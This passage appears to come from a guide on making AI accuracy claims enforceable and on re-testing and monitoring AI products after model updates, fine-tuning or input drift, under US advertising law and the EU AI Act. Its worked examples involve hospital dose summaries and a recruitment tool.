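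### When an accuracy claim becomes enforceable

Publishing an accuracy figure can create a legal obligation even where no law sets a minimum. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

Suppose a company advertises its dose summaries as "99% accurate" after testing them on typed letters. It sells the product to clinics that mostly use scans, where only 88% of the summaries are right. An authority can ask what evidence the company had for the advertised use without deciding how accurate dose summaries ought to be. In this case, the company had no evidence for scans.

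This avoids the hardest problem in setting an accuracy requirement, which is choosing the number, because the company has already chosen it. But a hallucination rate is much lower per sentence than per note, as in the Tortus AI study, so a seller that advertised "under 2% hallucinations" without giving the unit could mislead a hospital even if the figure were true. A usable claim specifies the error, the unit, the inputs, the version tested and the number of cases.

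Product makers should be especially careful about repeating a model provider's figure. "Built on a model that is 99.7% accurate" may be true of the model and still mislead customers about the product. A product maker that has tested only the model has no basis for a claim about the finished product.

A company can avoid having its published claims enforced against it by publishing none, or by using vague terms such as "industry-leading". The duty in Article 15(3) to declare accuracy partly solves this for high-risk products. For other products, the buyer can put the required accuracy in the contract, along with the test used to measure it. The contract should also specify the remedy if the product falls short. A hospital may benefit more from a right to return to the previous version than from a small refund.

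### When to test again

Evidence that was accurate at first can become outdated. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, which could include a hospital that fine-tunes a system it bought.

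Schnurr gives borderline examples of substantial changes to a recruitment tool. The vendor may replace the underlying model, or the employer may retrain the tool on the past year's applications, use it for many more kinds of job, or lower the score needed to be shortlisted. Lowering the score doesn't alter any code, but it can change who gets an interview. Whether each change counts as substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to define the planned changes broadly.

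A plan that simply allows "newer versions of the model" would be too permissive. It should also specify the test a new version must pass and the error limit it must meet before customers receive it.

For accuracy, the legal threshold is too high to serve as the trigger for a new test. A product maker should run at least a short test after any of these events, whether or not the law requires a full assessment:

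| Event | Sign to watch | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | A new version number, or changed answers to a fixed set of cases | The model provider beforehand; the product maker if it gets notice or reruns the cases |
| Fine-tuning | A new training run, or more errors on tasks outside the new training data | Whoever does the training |
| New tool | New permissions, extra steps in the logs, or failures after the tool is used | The product maker, or the deployer if it can connect tools itself |
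| New user group | New languages, departments or kinds of job, or more abandoned conversations | The deployer first; the product maker through account records |
| Drift in inputs | More scans, longer documents, unfamiliar drug names or more refusals | The deployer, and the product maker if it can see the inputs |

The model provider has to tell product makers about updates without being asked, since they can't ask about a change they don't know is coming. Schnurr calls this a "push" of information, as opposed to a "pull", in which the product maker requests information for its particular use. A good agreement needs both. The provider must also keep an up-to-date list of customers to notify, which is easy when the model is offered through a paid interface but often impossible when anyone can download it.

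A product maker can partly protect itself against unannounced updates by running the same 200 cases every week. If an update changes 1% of answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will change. Some answers will vary by chance even when the version stays the same, so the product maker should first measure that variation.

### How much an update can change

Changes between versions can be large and uneven. Claude Fable improved greatly on Humanity's First Exam between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but a product maker that had built its checks around 5.1's mistakes would still need to find out which mistakes 5.2 makes. On the same test, a lower reasoning setting reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's performance in mathematics and rule-following far more than in vision. Such an adjustment might hardly affect a product that reads photographs but could make one that applies benefit rules unusable.

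Fine-tuning can have similarly uneven results. The larger model that He and colleagues trained almost met its confidence targets on average, but missed them badly on hard factual questions. None of these results comes from a finished product in use, so a hospital can't use them to predict how much its dose errors will change after an update. But they show that an improved average is a poor reason to skip the test.

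A repeat test can take much less work than the first one. Suppose people have already checked the old version's doses in 3,000 letters and found two errors. The product maker runs the new version on the same letters and uses software to compare the doses. The two versions differ in only five letters, so people need to check just those five. If one difference corrects an old error and the other four are new errors, the total has risen from two to five. Five differences are too few to prove that the new version is worse, but four new wrong doses are a good reason to investigate before switching.

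This shortcut works best for outputs that software can compare, such as doses and dates. It becomes less reliable if developers keep tuning the product on the same letters, so the product maker should add new letters regularly.

### Monitoring rare errors

Gradual drift is harder to detect, because no event marks its start. Suppose a hospital checks 500 summaries a month and the true error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of finding no errors in a month falls only from 61% to 37%. A month without errors is therefore weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen, and the hospital could take many months to notice the change.

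The hospital will usually learn more quickly by watching the inputs. If the share of scanned letters rises from 2% to 10%, a sample of 500 will contain about 50 scans instead of 10. According to the provider's sheet, nobody tested the model on scans, so the hospital can start sending them to a person without waiting for a patient to receive a wrong dose, and continue until the product maker has tested them.

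For high-risk systems, the Act gives deployers part of this job. They must monitor the system according to its instructions, inform its provider of relevant findings, and retain the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when they use it as instructed, they must also tell the authorities and suspend its use.

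The deployer's logs may not be enough to find the cause. Schnurr notes that a product maker typically cannot access the logs that the provider generates behind an interface. If the hospital's errors double on a Tuesday, its records may show the letters and the wrong doses, but not whether the provider changed the model the night before. The product maker should ask for a version identifier with every answer and keep it with the output. It can then separate the errors by version and, if the old version is still available, run the same letters through both versions.
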